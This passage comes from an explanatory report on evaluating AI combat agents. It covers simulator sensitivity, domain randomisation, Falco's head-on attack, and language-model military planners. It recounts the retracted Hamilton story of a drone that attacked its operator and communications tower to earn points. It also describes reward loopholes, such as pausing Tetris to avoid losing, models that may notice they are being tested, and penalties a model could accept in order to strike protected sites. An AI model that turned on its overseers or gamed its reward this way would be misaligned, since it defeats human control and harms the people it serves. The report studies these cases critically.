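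Truncation did not obviously reduce performance. In 300 test fights, the last version without truncation won 111 more than it lost. The next version, which truncated only the selector's numbers, had a margin of 98, and two versions with truncation throughout had margins of 116 and 134. Chance could explain these differences.

Truncation makes a fight repeatable, but it doesn't make the agent better at handling a gust of wind, which disturbs an aircraft far more than a rounding error. A reversed result in one fight also doesn't prove that the overall win rate is unreliable, because losses that become wins may offset wins that become losses. Pope and colleagues don't report how many fights changed. An evaluator would want to run the full set on both processors and compare the win rates. The same check is useful when a simulator has two versions. BVR Sim has one in Python and a faster one in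 C++, and Sun and Tan warn that the two may differ in their models as well as in their rounding.

### A worked sensitivity table

The table below uses invented numbers. Suppose an agent and a simple scripted pilot each fly 1,000 fights per row against the same opponent. The starting positions are the same except where the row changes them. Each change affects only the aircraft under test.

| Change to the simulator | Agent's wins | Scripted pilot's wins |
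|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 45% |
| Different graphics processor | 79% | 45% |
| Aircraft 5% heavier | 78% | 44% |
| Random 10 ft error in opponent's position | 76% | 44% |
| Random 50 ft error in opponent's position | 43% | 40% |
| Controls delayed by 40 milliseconds | 71% | 44% |
| Controls delayed by 100 milliseconds | 34% | 42% |
| 10 ft error and 40-millisecond delay together | 55% | 43% |
| Weapon cone half as wide | 52% | 29% |
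| New starting positions | 61% | 45% |

Two win rates near 80%, each from 1,000 independent fights, can differ by about 3.5 points by chance alone, so the processor and the extra weight made no detectable difference.

Comparing the agent with the scripted pilot helps to show whether a change exposes a weakness in the agent or makes the fight harder for anyone. Both won about a third fewer fights when the width of the cone was halved, so the agent has no special problem with narrow weapons. With the longer delay, the agent lost 46 points and the scripted pilot lost only three. At some delay between 40 and 100 milliseconds, the scripted pilot becomes the better choice.

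Whether that matters depends on the real aircraft's delay. If engineers have measured it at 20 milliseconds, the 34% matters little in practice. If nobody has measured it, the evaluator should publish the range from 34% to 80% and get the measurement. The evaluator should also highlight any change that is both likely and damaging, even if many other changes are harmless.

The combined row is included because faults can make each other worse. The small position error and the short delay lowered the result by 4 and 9 points separately, but by 25 together. *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* (2025) found a similar pattern in a simulated running robot. Raising the delay from 3 steps to 24 cut the score from about 8,160 to 3,900, and adding 20% noise at the shorter delay cut it to 4,930. If each fault had reduced the score by the same proportion in combination as it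 did alone, the combined score would have been about 2,360, but it was 1,300. An evaluator can't test every combination, but should at least test combinations of faults that are likely to occur together.

### Training across many simulators

Domain randomisation changes the simulator's settings at random during training to make an agent less dependent on one simulator. Ordinary training maximises the policy's score at a single setting, ξ₀, while domain randomisation maximises the average of J(π, ξ) over a range of settings. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives typical ranges for racing drones, varying thrust, drag and inertia by up to 10% either way and mass by up to 5%, and adding a random delay of up to 40 milliseconds.

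The fleet with 24 missiles shows how this can reduce performance. Suppose that in training the enemy ships stop four missiles each in 60% of battles and three each in the other 40%. The bold policy then sinks 2.4 ships on average and the cautious one sinks three, so the agent learns to be cautious. If the real ships stop only three missiles each, the agent still sinks three ships, while one trained for exactly that case would have sunk six.

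Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025), in *One Net to Rule Them All*, measured this effect on real racing drones. They trained policies with different amounts of variation in the simulated drone, then flew each policy three times round a figure-eight of gates, for 12 seconds each time. On the smaller of their two drones, the policy trained without variation passed 46 gates in simulation but only five to seven in the air. The policy trained with 10% variation also passed 46 in simulation, and it passed 38 or 39 in the air. With 30% variation, the policy passed 41 in simulation and 37 in the air.

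The policy with the highest simulated score was therefore the worst in reality. Increasing the variation beyond 10% mostly made the small drone slower, though on the larger drone the 20% policy passed slightly more gates than the 10% policy. Ferede and colleagues also trained a single policy to fly both drones. It passed 31 gates on the smaller one, about a fifth fewer than the best policy trained for that drone alone. Giving the network its recent actions, or even the drone's true parameters, brought no clear improvement, although the researchers had expected either to help it adapt to whichever drone it was flying.

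Better training methods can reduce the performance lost by training on varied conditions. Green and colleagues varied the race track during training, replacing each track once the policy stopped improving on it. The resulting policy was 14.5% slower than specialists that had each trained on one track, but it completed 69.8% of laps on unfamiliar tracks, where the specialists completed none.

In BVR Sim, training in several aircraft did little harm to performance. An agent trained in all five aircraft won 65.9% of its fights in the F-16, against 52.8% for an agent trained only in the F-16, and it did only slightly worse in the F-22. It may have learned better tactics from the variety, or the F-16 specialist's training may have gone badly. With only one agent of each kind, we can't tell which. Even the more widely trained agent won only 0.3% of its fights in the F-22 with the F-16's controller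 settings, so practice in several aircraft didn't prepare it for a mismatched controller.

Varied training therefore doesn't replace perturbation tests, which should go beyond the ranges used in training. PHANG-MAN was trained without domain randomisation, which Pope and colleagues left for later work. Gavin, Lacroix and Bronz (2026) also did without it in *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, where they trained drones to catch other drones in a net. They report that their policies remain sensitive to errors in the drone's mass, inertia and motor limits.

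### Correct code and a correct model

A perturbation test can vary only what the simulator contains. Changing the settings would not have shown how Falco coped with the risk of a collision, because collisions seem to have had no effect in that simulator. Finding out whether a simulator leaves out or misrepresents something important requires comparing it with the real world.

The US Department of Defense requires two checks on its simulations, verification and validation. Verification means checking whether a simulation matches its developer's description and specifications, while validation means determining how accurately it represents the real world for a particular intended use (DoD, 2024).

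The AlphaDogfight damage rule shows the difference between verification and validation. To verify the rule, a programmer could place a target in the cone at 1,750 ft and confirm that it loses half a unit of health per second. A program that mistook metres for feet would fail this test. To validate the rule, somebody would need data on what an F-16's gun does to an aircraft at different ranges, because the code could pass every verification test and still model gunnery poorly.

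Validation also covers only the conditions that somebody has checked. DoD's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024) forbids official approval of a simulation until verification and validation are both complete for the relevant part of the system's operating range. This is hard to achieve for a learning agent, because its search for a higher score can lead it into extreme manoeuvres for which there may be little flight data. A simulation that is accurate in ordinary turns may be badly wrong in these manoeuvres.

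The parts of a simulator often differ greatly in quality. *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* uses JSBSim, which models aerodynamics in detail, to calculate the motion of its F-16s and A-4s 100 times a second. Both aircraft have the same gun, which at every step has an 80% chance of destroying a target within 3.5 kilometres and inside an 8-degree cone. At 100 steps a second, a target that stays in the cone for a twentieth of a second has about one chance in 3,000 of surviving. The gun is much less realistic than the flight model, so an accurate description of the flight model as realistic may lead a reader to assume wrongly that the whole fight is.

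The imbalance has practical causes. JSBSim is free, and any instrumented flight can provide data to check a flight model. Data on radars and missiles are often secret, and nobody can test evasion by firing live missiles at a crewed fighter. Sun and Tan acknowledge that their radar and missile models are simplified and that their treatment of electronic warfare, weather and countermeasures is incomplete. Models of foreign weapons are even harder to check. The Defense Intelligence Agency makes the final decision on whether DoD simulations represent foreign forces accurately, while a university laboratory has to rely on public estimates.

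DoD warns that good models can also produce wrong results when they are connected. Suppose a radar model updates a target's position once a second and passes it to a missile model designed for continuous tracking. Both may be accurate on their own, but a fighter flying at 250 metres per second moves 250 metres between updates, so the simulated missile would keep steering towards a place the target had already left.

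DoD's procedure is to use the simulation to predict a live test, run the test, and correct the model where the prediction was wrong. Gavin and colleagues did something similar on a small scale, comparing a real drone's recorded motion with the simulator's prediction for each hundredth of a second. Accuracy over such a short interval is encouraging but limited evidence, because small errors can build up over a whole fight, as small differences between Lockheed Martin's graphics processors did.

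## Judging an unexpected manoeuvre

Even in a well-checked simulator, an agent may win with a manoeuvre nobody expected. Pilots watching the replay might disagree about whether it was brilliant, reckless or a bug, and the win rate can't show which of them is right. The head-on gun attack divided opinion in this way after the AlphaDogfight Trials.

An evaluator can work through the problem in six steps:

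1. Establish from the logs that the manoeuvre happened.
2. Reproduce it.
3. Find which part of the score rewarded it.
4. Restore, one at a time, the costs that the simulator left out.
5. Let an opponent prepare for it.
6. Compare it with the aircraft's purpose.

There are four possible verdicts:

| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Sound | The advantage survives realistic costs and a prepared opponent, and the risks suit the aircraft's purpose |
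| Simulation artefact | The advantage disappears once the evaluator corrects something the simulator omitted or misstated |
| Effective but unacceptable | The advantage survives, but the aircraft's owner would not accept the losses or risks |
| Undetermined | The evidence doesn't yet support any other verdict |

An evaluator judges a manoeuvre for a particular job, so the same attack could be unacceptable in a crewed fighter and sound in a cheap drone. An evaluator who answers "undetermined" should also name the test that would settle the question.

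### Establishing that it happened

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying surface-to-air missile sites. A human operator had the final say over each strike and sometimes refused. DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue AI-enabled* (2023) quotes Hamilton as saying that the drone then "killed the operator." He said that when the trainers began deducting points for this, the drone destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

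Hamilton withdrew the story after it went viral. In his correction, reproduced in The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was A “Thought Experiment”*, he says that he "mis-spoke" and that the story was a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military. He added, "We've never run that experiment, nor would we need to", because the outcome was plausible anyway. An Air Force spokesperson, quoted in Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* (2023), also denied that the service had run any such simulation. Full Fact could not check every simulation that the Air Force or its partners might have run, but its *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) concludes that there is no evidence for the claim, since the original source has retracted it.

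A request for the logs would have exposed the problem. Logs from a real run would also have explained some gaps in the story. The drone apparently needed permission to attack a missile site but not to attack its own operator. Destroying the tower would have helped only if the simulator treated silence as permission. The War Zone also asked why the designers would deduct points for attacking friendly forces when they could have made such attacks impossible.

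Retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told DefenseScoop that he didn't think the story could have happened as described. But the incentive in it makes sense. Suppose each missile site is worth 10 points and the operator refuses three strikes per mission. A drone that gets rid of the operator gains 30 points, which outweighs a 20-point penalty for doing so. To learn this, the drone would have to come across it during training, so somebody would have had to build a simulator in which the drone could hit the operator.

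Paul Scharre, who studies military AI at the Center for a New American Security, told DefenseScoop that learning agents often do surprising things, usually because they take instructions literally or find loopholes in the reward, and rarely because they understand the situation and turn on their controllers. He gave the example of a program that learned to pause Tetris just before the last brick fell, so that it never lost. Hamilton's thought experiment is a good reason to test whether an agent will attack its own side's communications, but it isn't evidence that any agent has done so.

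The head-on gun attack easily passes this first step. DARPA broadcast the fights, and DeMay and colleagues describe a viewer that showed each aircraft's path, health and weapon cone, the agent's commands, and how the controls responded. The details still need checking against the record. For example, Scharre (2023), in *AI's Inhuman Advantage*, gives the score against the human pilot as 15–0, while the organisers give 5–0.

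The claim that Falco sometimes passed within 100 ft of a collision comes from a press report that doesn't say how often this happened. An evaluator would calculate the closest distance in every pass. With positions recorded 50 times a second and a closing speed of 1,500 ft per second, the aircraft move 30 ft relative to each other between records. Two wingtips could touch in that interval, so the calculation has to estimate each aircraft's path between recorded positions.

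### Reproducing it and finding what rewarded it

The evaluator next reruns the fight from the same starting position, then from slightly different ones, and if possible with another agent trained separately under the same rules. Rare behaviour takes many reruns to detect. If a manoeuvre appears in 1% of fights, there is a 37% chance that it won't appear in 100 reruns, and a 5% chance that it won't appear in 300.

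Falco attacked head-on against other agents as well as against Banger, so the behaviour wasn't a response to one opponent. Lockheed Martin's agent, PHANG-MAN, learned a version of it too. Pope and colleagues say PHANG-MAN took aggressive shots head-on and from the side in its own 5–0 match against a human pilot. The two companies trained their agents separately and with different rewards, which suggests that the attack came more from the rules of the fight than from a quirk of Heron's training.

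To find which parts of the score rewarded a manoeuvre, the evaluator adds up each part over the seconds the manoeuvre lasted. Avoided losses count as well as gains. The Tetris program, for example, gained nothing by pausing but avoided defeat. In the head-on attack, the official score rewarded only damage, and the damage rate was highest at the closest range. Heron's training reward depended mainly on distance and aim, and flying straight at the opponent improved both. Neither the official score nor, as far as Heron has described it, the training reward penalised nearly hitting the other aircraft.

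### A plain failure: hitting the hard deck

Heron's earlier agents dived below the hard deck in almost half of their defensive situations. This behaviour is easier to judge. An aircraft that did this lost the fight, so the official score gave the agents no reason to do it. They probably hadn't yet learned to keep their height while turning to escape.

The training reward is still worth checking, because a dive that loses the fight may earn the agent a higher reward than flying on. For example, an agent might lose 1 point for every step in which an opponent hits it, and 20 points for hitting the deck, which ends the fight. If it expects another 50 steps of hits, it loses fewer points by diving. Heron's Ben Bell doesn't describe the reward that the early agents trained on, so this explanation remains possible. He told Aviation Week that Heron focused on eliminating hard-deck losses for the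 final trial.

Hard-deck losses can also make the winner look better than it is. According to the Center for Public Integrity, one of the four finalists crashed three times on the last day. In Lockheed's final test, 8 of PHANG-MAN's 191 wins came from opponents that dropped below the deck. Forcing an enemy into the ground is a legitimate tactic, but some opponents fly into it without being forced. An evaluator can distinguish the two by having the same opponents fly similar turns with nobody chasing them and counting how often they still drop below the deck.

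### Restoring the missing costs

In this step the evaluator adds something the simulator left out, such as collisions, whereas a perturbation test changes a number the simulator already contains. Adding the missing effects one at a time shows which omissions the tactic depended on, and a final run with all the effects shows how they combine.

For the head-on attack, collisions and debris are the obvious things to check first. The table uses invented numbers. Suppose the attacker destroys 80 enemies and loses 20 aircraft in 100 fights. When the simulator models collisions, 5% of fights end in a collision that destroys both aircraft. When it models debris, 10% of winners also fly into the wreckage and are lost. Each total is 1 point per enemy aircraft destroyed, minus the value of the attacker's own losses.

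| Costs in the simulator | Own aircraft worth the same as the enemy's | Own aircraft worth three times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60 | 20 |
| Collisions | 57 | 9 |
| Debris | 52 | −4 |
| Both | 49 | −14 |

If the aircraft are of equal value, collisions and debris together reduce the attack's benefit by less than a fifth, because a collision also destroys an enemy aircraft. If the attacker's aircraft is worth three times as much as the enemy's, perhaps because it has a pilot aboard, the losses from debris alone outweigh the benefit. Nobody has published the real collision and debris rates for passes like Falco's, so an evaluator would have to estimate them and show how the totals change over a plausible range.

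These totals assume that the agent keeps flying in the same way. The evaluator should therefore run each test twice, once with the frozen agent and once after retraining it with the new penalty. A frozen agent may keep crashing only because it never learned that other aircraft are solid. If the retrained agent still attacks head-on, breaks off a little earlier and wins nearly as often, the basic idea was sound and only the last few hundred feet were an artefact. If it gives up the attack altogether, the tactic probably worked because the penalty was missing.

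The simulator also lacked a gun that could miss or run out of ammunition. This may matter more than collisions, because it affects whether the attack does any damage. The evaluator would need to model individual bullets, with a limited supply and realistic spread, and retrain the agent so it could learn when to fire.

### Training rules and combat rules

Pilots are not allowed to fly the head-on attack in training because it is too dangerous to practise on colleagues. Critics of the manoeuvre can cite this ban, but it doesn't show that the attack would fail against an enemy. US rules of this kind appear in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Operations Rules and Procedures* (2022), whose stated scope is air-to-air and air-to-surface training.

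It helps to ask what harm a training rule prevents and whether that harm also exists in combat. The rule that keeps aircraft 500 ft apart prevents collisions, which are just as physically possible in combat, although the other aircraft then belongs to an enemy. The distance also protects pilots from debris, which is a greater danger in combat because pilots don't destroy their targets in training.

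The danger depends heavily on the range at which the kill happens. Suppose the aircraft are closing at 1,500 ft per second and the wreckage keeps coming at about the same speed. A 9 g turn moves the attacker only about 16 ft out of the way after a kill at 500 ft, but about 145 ft after a kill at 1,500 ft, when it has a full second to turn. A head-on shot from longer range is therefore much easier to justify than one taken at the minimum distance, though it is also harder to aim with a real gun.

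The hard deck is a safety rule that keeps aircraft above 1,000 ft. In a war, aircraft can fly below that height, and an enemy may escape there. An agent trained never to fly that low has learned to treat the rule as a physical limit. Its developers would have to replace the deck with terrain and retrain the agent before using it in combat.

Banger's training habits may also have contributed to his defeat. He told Aviation Week that he might not be comfortable flying where he could hit something, or taking a head-on gunshot, and that the AI would exploit this. He would bring the same habits to a real fight, at least at first, so that part of Falco's advantage could carry over to combat, even though the simulated gun exaggerated its value.

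### Letting an opponent prepare

Banger had only five fights to work out an answer. DeMay and colleagues say that in the last one he survived the early merges with aggressive out-of-plane manoeuvring. This means turning out of the plane in which the two aircraft have been manoeuvring, for example by pulling up or diving across the attacker's path, so that the attacker has to roll and aim again. Banger still lost, but his partial success suggests that a pilot with more practice might find a real counter.

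PHANG-MAN usually gained the better position when it survived the first pass, so surviving that pass might be enough. An evaluator could train several new opponents against the frozen Falco, rewarding some only for winning and others also for surviving the opening pass. If these opponents found a reliable defence, Falco's win rate would fall sharply, and an enemy might learn the same defence.

An enemy could also copy the attack. If two equally good agents both used it, each side would lose about one aircraft for every enemy aircraft it destroyed, however well the tactic had worked against opponents that weren't expecting it. The tactic would still favour whichever side could replace its aircraft more cheaply.

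If the simulator models collisions, a head-on pass also becomes a game of chicken. An agent that never turns away can force a cautious opponent to break off and give up its shot. But if both agents learn never to turn, they collide. The evaluator should therefore test the agent against opponents with different levels of caution.

### Comparing the tactic with the aircraft's purpose

Banger himself saw a use for the attack. If an uncrewed aircraft were fighting alongside him, he told Aviation Week, "I would love to have it take that high-aspect gunshot on the enemy." (A high-aspect shot is one at the front of the target.) Peter Singer, who writes about robots in war, suggested to the Center for Public Integrity that AI aircraft could serve as "sacrificial lambs", drawing enemy fire away from human pilots. Pope and colleagues present PHANG-MAN's more cautious style as suitable for a co-pilot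 or wingman whose priority is self-preservation. Lockheed had an interest in saying so after losing the final, but the distinction between aircraft that can be sacrificed and those that must protect themselves is real.

Some invented numbers show how much the purpose matters. Suppose an air force tries two tactics in 150 fights each. Tactic A destroys 90 enemy aircraft and loses 40 of its own, and the other 20 fights have no winner. Tactic B destroys 70 and loses 10, and 70 fights have no winner. If an enemy aircraft is worth 1 and one's own is worth L, then

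value of A = 90 − 40L
value of B = 70 − 10L

| Value of one's own aircraft (L) | Tactic A | Tactic B | Better tactic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 86 | 69 | A |
| ⅔ | 63.3 | 63.3 | Equal |
| 1 | 50 | 60 | B |
| 3 | −30 | 40 | B |

B is better if both sides' aircraft are worth the same, and A is better if one's own are worth a tenth as much as the enemy's. The two are equal when one's own aircraft are worth two-thirds as much. Anyone judging only by the ratio of kills to losses would always choose B, which gets seven kills per loss against A's 2.25.

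The ratio is the better guide when aircraft cannot be replaced and there is plenty of time. An air force that can lose no more than 40 aircraft gets 90 kills from A and 280 from B, although B needs four times as many fights. If the enemy aircraft are bombers on their way to a city, time is short, and B's 70 indecisive fights look much worse. The formula gives no value to stopping an attack or to letting one through, so the evaluator would have to add that value.

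L should include more than the purchase price. A drone's owner might also count the sensors and software an enemy could recover from the wreckage, and the missions the drone would otherwise have flown. For a crewed aircraft, many people would object to putting a price on the pilot's life. A commander could instead set a maximum acceptable risk of losing the pilot, and choose the most effective tactic within that limit.

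An evaluator can reject Falco's attack for crewed fighters without further tests of how well it works. Passing within 100 ft of an enemy at closing speeds of 1,000 mph would be unacceptable as a routine tactic even if it worked, especially when the aircraft has missiles.

For a cheap uncrewed aircraft, the right verdict on the attack is "undetermined", because it has not been tested with a realistic gun, imperfect sensors, collisions and debris, and opponents trained to survive the first pass. Some version of it seems likely to work under those conditions, since steady aim and a willingness to accept risk are useful outside the simulator too. Without automatic damage and risk-free near-misses, though, it would probably win less often than it did in 2020.

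### Debriefs, replays and explanation methods

Air forces already analyse fights by replaying them with the pilots afterwards. The laboratory modelled its viewer on the ones US pilots use for debriefs at Nellis Air Force Base and Naval Air Station Fallon. Janes reports that Heron studied its agent's flight patterns with a replay tool called TacView and held debriefs with a subcontractor to find problems. At Lockheed, the experts who guided the reward shaping watched a few recordings of each policy.

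Pilots watching a replay can notice things that the scores don't record, such as an attacker leaving itself no way out. But Falco can't explain what it saw or what it was trying to do, as a pilot can in an ordinary debrief, so reviewers have to guess and may credit it with a plan it didn't have. They can also miss important behaviour if they watch only a few replays. If an agent does something dangerous in one fight out of 20, a reviewer who watches five fights has a 77% chance of never seeing it.

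Flying against an agent gives pilots more information for judging its manoeuvres than watching a recording does. *Towards Human Engagement with Realistic AI Combat Pilots* connects trained agents to VR-Forces, a simulator used by defence organisations, so that people can fight them from a cockpit. The project plans to collect pilots' feedback and study manoeuvres that humans would not expect, but it has not yet reported results from either.

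In a simulator, unlike in a live debrief, the evaluator can also return to the moment before a manoeuvre, change one fact and let the fight continue. This would quickly have exposed one of PHANG-MAN's faults. If the evaluator had taken a fight in which the opponent had 2% of its health left, raised the figure to 100% and run it again, PHANG-MAN would have made exactly the same next move, because none of its policies received the opponent's health. Comparing the two runs would have shown that it did not take into account how close it was to winning.

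The evaluator can also change what the agent does. To measure what Falco gained by pressing its attack, the evaluator could pause many fights when the aircraft were 800 ft apart, then run each fight twice, once with Falco in control and once with a forced turn away. Comparing the results would give the extra kills, the extra losses and the change in the closest distance between the aircraft. These numbers would be only as accurate as the simulator. The changed situations should also be ones that could arise in a fight, since an agent may behave oddly in a state that no fight would produce.

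Explanation methods try to show why a learned policy chose an action. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites studies of agents that play Atari games and of software that keeps aircraft safely apart, but there seem to be few results from combat. One comes from *Fighter Jet Navigation and Combat using Deep Reinforcement Learning with Explainable AI* (2025), which uses a grid to compare the actions an agent chose with the alternatives. Each cell gives the average reward over 1,000 test runs for one combination of chosen and alternative action. When the agent chose to shoot, shooting brought a higher average reward than the other actions.

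Comparing the reward for the chosen action with the rewards for its alternatives is a useful check that the agent has learned what its reward was meant to teach. It is much less useful for judging an unexpected manoeuvre, because all these rewards come from the same simulator. For Falco, a grid of these rewards might well show that flying on at the opponent earned more than turning away. That would be true under the rules of the trials, but it would not measure the risk of a collision. An average over 1,000 runs can also hide the few cases in which the chosen action was a mistake.

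PHANG-MAN's design allows a simpler kind of explanation, because its selector switched between three flying policies. In one fight that Pope and colleagues plot, the agent overshot its opponent after about 10 seconds, then held it in the weapon cone from about 22 to 26 seconds and won. The plot shows which policy had control at each moment, so a reviewer can trace a strange manoeuvre to, for example, the aggressive shooter and look up what that policy was rewarded for. The plot doesn't show why the selector chose that policy, or what happened inside it.

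Replaying fights from altered states looks like the most useful of these aids for judging a manoeuvre, because it tests a specific explanation instead of only suggesting one. Pilots' comments and explanation methods are more useful for deciding which fights to replay and what to change in them.

### Familiar moves, and surprising moves in Go

Experts tend to think flying is sound if it looks familiar. When the agents improved in early 2020, Colonel Javorsek praised them for doing things that pilots thought looked a lot like basic fighter manoeuvres. For its own entry, Georgia Tech's team interviewed pilots, who said the way to win was to get behind the opponent and stay there. Heron won by facing its opponents instead, which fighter pilots don't typically do (GTRI, 2020).

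Lockheed built the same preference into PHANG-MAN. Fighter pilots helped design the reward for its control-zone policy. The reward gave points for hits from any direction, but its position score rated a head-on pass no better than having an enemy on one's tail. That rating makes sense for a pilot who wants to survive, but it didn't fit the AlphaDogfight rules well. Many of a pilot's habits exist because of blackouts, blind spots or training rules, some of which don't apply to an uncrewed aircraft.

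A familiar manoeuvre can also be an artefact. An agent might fly a textbook chase from behind and succeed only because the simulator gives it the opponent's exact turn rate. An evaluator should therefore put a random sample of ordinary-looking wins through the same procedure. The evaluator could also test the experts by showing them recorded fights without identifying the pilots, stopping each recording before the end and asking who will win. If they keep picking the more conventional pilot and are often wrong, their sense of what looks right deserves less weight.

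The opposite mistake, encouraged by the game of Go, is to assume that a strange move must be brilliant. In its match against the champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo played a move that surprised him so much that he left the room. Scharre reports that AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of a human playing it. That figure measures how unusual the move was, not how good it was, since a terrible move can be just as unlikely.

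A surprising move is easier to justify in Go than in air combat because the rules of Go define the whole game. A program that practises Go on a computer is playing the real game, so an evaluator doesn't have to account for debris or any other harm the simulation left out. The aim is also settled, since both players want to win. AlphaGo tries to maximise its chance of winning and ignores the margin, which is correct because a half-point win counts in full. In air combat, the margin includes the aircraft and people lost. Only a prepared opponent remains a serious test in both, as the attacks on KataGo showed for Go.

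The comparison has nevertheless influenced how people talk about air combat. A slide in a talk by Colonel Javorsek (2021), in *Air Combat Simulation and Training*, quotes Graham Allison and Eric Schmidt. They cite AlphaGo and AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, to argue that AI will dominate humans "in any structured contest between offense and defense". The 5–0 result in a simulated dogfight, which is a structured contest, fits the claim, but a real dogfight has far less structure because the enemy can use a weapon or tactic that the simulation's rules don't cover.

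Even in video games, a small change to the rules can cause serious problems for an agent. OpenAI Five, a team of agents that played Dota 2, won 99.4% of more than 7,000 online games. Yet Scharre says that whenever the game's developer added characters, items or maps, the researchers had to modify the model by hand, because retraining it from scratch would have cost too much. When an audience chose a poor set of characters for the agents, the agents kept using their usual tactics and played badly.

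## Evaluating language models as tacticians

Unlike the Dota 2 agents, a language model (the kind of program behind today's chatbots) can attempt a changed game as soon as someone adds the new rule to its instructions. It learned from a huge collection of text and has usually never trained in the simulator, so it is quick to set up but can also fail in ways that a trained dogfighting policy can't.

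### From a written situation to orders

In an early experiment at the US Army Research Laboratory, *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) put GPT-4 Turbo in command of 16 units in StarCraft II, a video game the laboratory had adapted to resemble a ground battle. The model received the mission in plain English, the coordinates of four bridges over a river, and a list of each unit's identification number, type, side and position. It then wrote a course of action, the military term for a candidate plan, with one order for every friendly unit. The model could order a unit either to go to a point, fighting any enemy on the way, or to attack a particular enemy. Software translated each order into a game command, and the units followed their opening orders until the battle ended.

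Newer systems use simulators built for military analysis. Johns Hopkins APL's *Generative AI Wargaming Promises to Accelerate Mission Analysis* (2025) describes a three-player wargame in AFSIM, a simulator in common military use, in which a person or a language model can play any role. APL's *GenWar Sim* lets users type in ordinary language, while AFSIM calculates the results from physics. If a language model also decided who hit whom, a plan might win only because it read well.

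A policy trained in a simulator chooses from the actions the simulator offers, and its training has already penalised many that don't work. A language model writes its orders as text, so it can give invalid ones, such as commanding a unit that doesn't exist or telling a unit to fire a weapon it doesn't carry. It may also react to the wording of its instructions, give reasons that don't match its orders, or work out that it is being tested. One advantage for evaluators is that a language model that has never trained in the simulator has had no chance to find loopholes there by trial and error, though it may still spot one in the written rules.

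### Can the simulator run the plan?

The first check is mechanical. Every order must name a real unit and give it a task within its capabilities, ammunition and weapon range. Even the sample plan in Goecks and Waytowich's instructions to the model would fail a strict check, because its order for an aviation unit carries an infantry unit's number and leaves out the target's coordinates.

In *Age of LLM* (2026), a one-on-one strategy game between language models, about 5.9% of actions were illegal under the latest rules. At that rate, a plan with 20 orders would have a 70% chance of containing at least one illegal order if errors were independent. Evaluators should therefore report the share of plans with no errors as well as the share of valid orders.

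Software can catch many of these errors before the battle. *IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule-based checker that sends each violation back to the model for repair. Evaluators of such a system need separate figures for first attempts and repaired plans, along with the time the repairs took. *DungeonBench* (2026), which tests models on Dungeons & Dragons combat, avoids the problem by having the simulator list the legal options and the model choose one. This isolates the model's tactical judgement but can't show whether the model would write a usable order by itself.

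*World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II* (2026) follows the common practice of pausing the game while the language model decides what to do. In a real air battle, an aircraft flying at 250 metres per second covers 15 kilometres in a minute, so a plan that takes a minute to produce would rely on badly outdated positions. At least some test runs should let the simulation continue while the model plans.

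### The Air Force's planning trials

A plan can pass every mechanical check and still be foolish. In 2025 the US Air Force compared human and machine plans in a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In the second experiment, in July, seven teams of developers had two weeks to build software that matched weapons to targets.

Officials gave different accounts of the results. Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force said in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that the software took about eight seconds to produce ten plans, while the human operators took 16 minutes to produce three. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the programme, said in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* that the machines were 16 times faster and produced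 30 times as many solutions. By Claude's figures, the software was 120 times faster and produced about three times as many plans. They may have been describing different tools or different tasks.

They also stressed different aspects of the plans' quality. The general said that not all the machine plans were viable, and gave the example of choosing an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather. Ohlund said the software's error rate was similar to that of humans, and the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* also reports that its accuracy was on a par with theirs. Both accounts can be true if the human operators also made many mistakes. Ohlund projected that a single fix would have raised one company's share of valid recommendations from about 70% to more than 90%.

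Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems, or roughly 300 per problem. If 70% were valid, a battle manager would face about 90 invalid options for each problem. The software ranked its recommendations, so the validity of the top few matters much more than the average, but the officials didn't say how many of the top few were valid.

The third experiment, in September, produced the most quoted result. Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, and that the tools could produce plans in under a minute. People took about 19 minutes, and only 48% of their plans met the same standard.

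That comparison favours the machines in several ways. It sets the best of several tools against typical human performance, when a fairer one would have used the best human team or the average tool. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Ohlund said that the scenario deliberately took operators outside their normal training, and that the company with the 97% result had reformatted all the data beforehand so that its software could read it. The simulation also couldn't fully include weather, so people had to announce effects such as airfield closures. This gap is significant because the general's July example of a bad plan had involved weather.

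None of these accounts gives the number of plans the judges examined or identifies which tools used language models. Viability was also a judgement about the plans, and the officials reported no win rate from battles fought with them. Whether the machine plans would win more battles is still undetermined.

Later trials haven't filled the gap. In May 2026 the Air Force linked three kinds of tool, one to identify objects, one to match weapons to them and one to write plans. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, one captain says his team completed five or six tasks in the time it had needed for one. Ohlund said analysis of the data was still under way. Accuracy matters more when tools are linked, because if each of three tools is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only 73% of the time. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization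 in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) covers another trial but gives no performance figures.

### Does the plan obey its constraints?

A commander may forbid attacks near a hospital or require that an escort stay with a tanker. The evaluator should treat these as conditions the plan must meet, because with a points penalty a model could attack a protected site and still get a better score.

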